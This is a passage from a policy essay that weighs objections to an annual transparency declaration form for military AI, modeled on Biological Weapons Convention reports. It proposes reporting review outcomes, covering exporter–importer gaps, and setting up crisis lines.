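A declaration form suits military AI better than biology in one respect. Readers of BWC reports cannot be sure of a government's intentions, which determine whether its biological work is legal. Governments openly use AI for military purposes, so their neighbors mainly need to know whether a system might behave in a way its owner did not intend. Even hostile governments share an interest in preventing that. Information on testing and suspensions is directly relevant to this risk, though not conclusive.

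### Objections to an AI form

A state can install a declared AI system in another unit, or send it to an ally, in minutes, but it cannot quickly build a second BSL-4 laboratory. Engineers may also change the system many times a year, so a report due in April could describe a version that nobody uses any more. A list of models would be nearly worthless after a few months. A list of military uses would stay accurate for longer, because an army still needs drones, launchers and trained crews before copied software can attack anything. The form should therefore describe what AI does in the armed forces and treat version numbers as a minor detail.

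A safety report also does not cover how a state will use a system. Thompson Chengeta, a law professor on the UN advisory board, told his colleagues that small technical gestures cannot restore trust lost over fundamental legal questions. The use of Maven against Iran supports his point. Iran objected to the attack itself, so evidence that the software reliably identified its chosen targets would not have reassured it. Better testing can even make an enemy's weapons more frightening. A form could still reduce the fear of accidents, but governments should not expect it to reassure the likely targets of a reliable system.

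The most practical objection is that states may report procedures instead of results. A government can truthfully write that it tests every system rigorously, has senior officials approve each one and trains all operators. Dugway had written procedures and certified every batch of its anthrax as dead, though some batches contained live spores. Test scores would be more informative, but publishing them might reveal to an enemy the weather or terrain in which a system fails.

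As a compromise, states could report the outcomes of reviews without the scores. Each year a state could give the number of systems it reviewed, the number it rejected or sent back for changes, and the number it approved with restrictions. If it had reviewed 40 systems in five years and rejected none, others could reasonably ask whether the reviews were strict enough. An official could add projects that were sure to be rejected, but that would take more effort than writing a paragraph about rigorous testing.

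Differences in technical expertise would also be a problem. The advisory board warns of a two-tier system in which states with less technical capacity cannot carry out some measures. A small country that imports armed drones might have no engineers able to classify or test them. The exporting state could complete part of the entry, and readers could then compare the seller's account with the buyer's. Sellers may resist, since an incident report could drive away customers.

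Participation is a more serious problem. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* asks whether middle powers will carry such measures forward while the United States and China stand back. The 45 signatories of the A Coruña document could begin without those two countries, since they have already agreed in principle to share information. Many signatories are allies, so their reports would do little to calm a dangerous rivalry. But they could find out which questions officials can answer, much as Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands tested one another's BWC forms. The advisory board's findings suggest some caution, because states tend to lose interest in stand-alone transparency measures. RSIS also thinks it unclear whether there will be another REAIM summit, so the signatories would need a more permanent office to collect the reports.

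An annual form would be too slow for an emergency. If an autonomous aircraft crossed a border because of a software fault, the two governments would have minutes to prevent a military response, but the incident might not appear on the form until the following year. They would need a crisis line staffed by people with the authority to explain what had happened and order the aircraft back.
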